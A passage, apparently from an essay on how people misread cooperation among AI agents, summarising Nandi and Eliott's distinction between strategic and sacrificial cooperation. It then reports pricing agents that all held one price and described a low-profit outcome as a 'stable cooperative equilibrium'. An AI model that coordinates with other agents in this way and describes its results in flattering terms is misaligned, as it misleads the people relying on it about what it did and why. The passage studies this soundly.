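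Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, worry about an earlier step, the choice of words. Observers see agents coordinate, call it cooperation, and then assume that the agents share their moral values. Their example is harvesting robots that appear to work as a team but only follow preset paths that keep them from colliding. Nandi and Eliott also distinguish strategic cooperation, which serves the agent's own interests, from sacrificial cooperation, in which the agent accepts a loss without any assurance of a return. People may expect sacrificial cooperation from a machine that cooperates only strategically.

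Nandi and Eliott offer no experiments and deliberately avoid proposing their own definitions, so we can't tell from their argument how often this misreading leads to bad decisions. But Lee's pricing agents suggest that it could easily happen. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the profit it would have made under ordinary competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.
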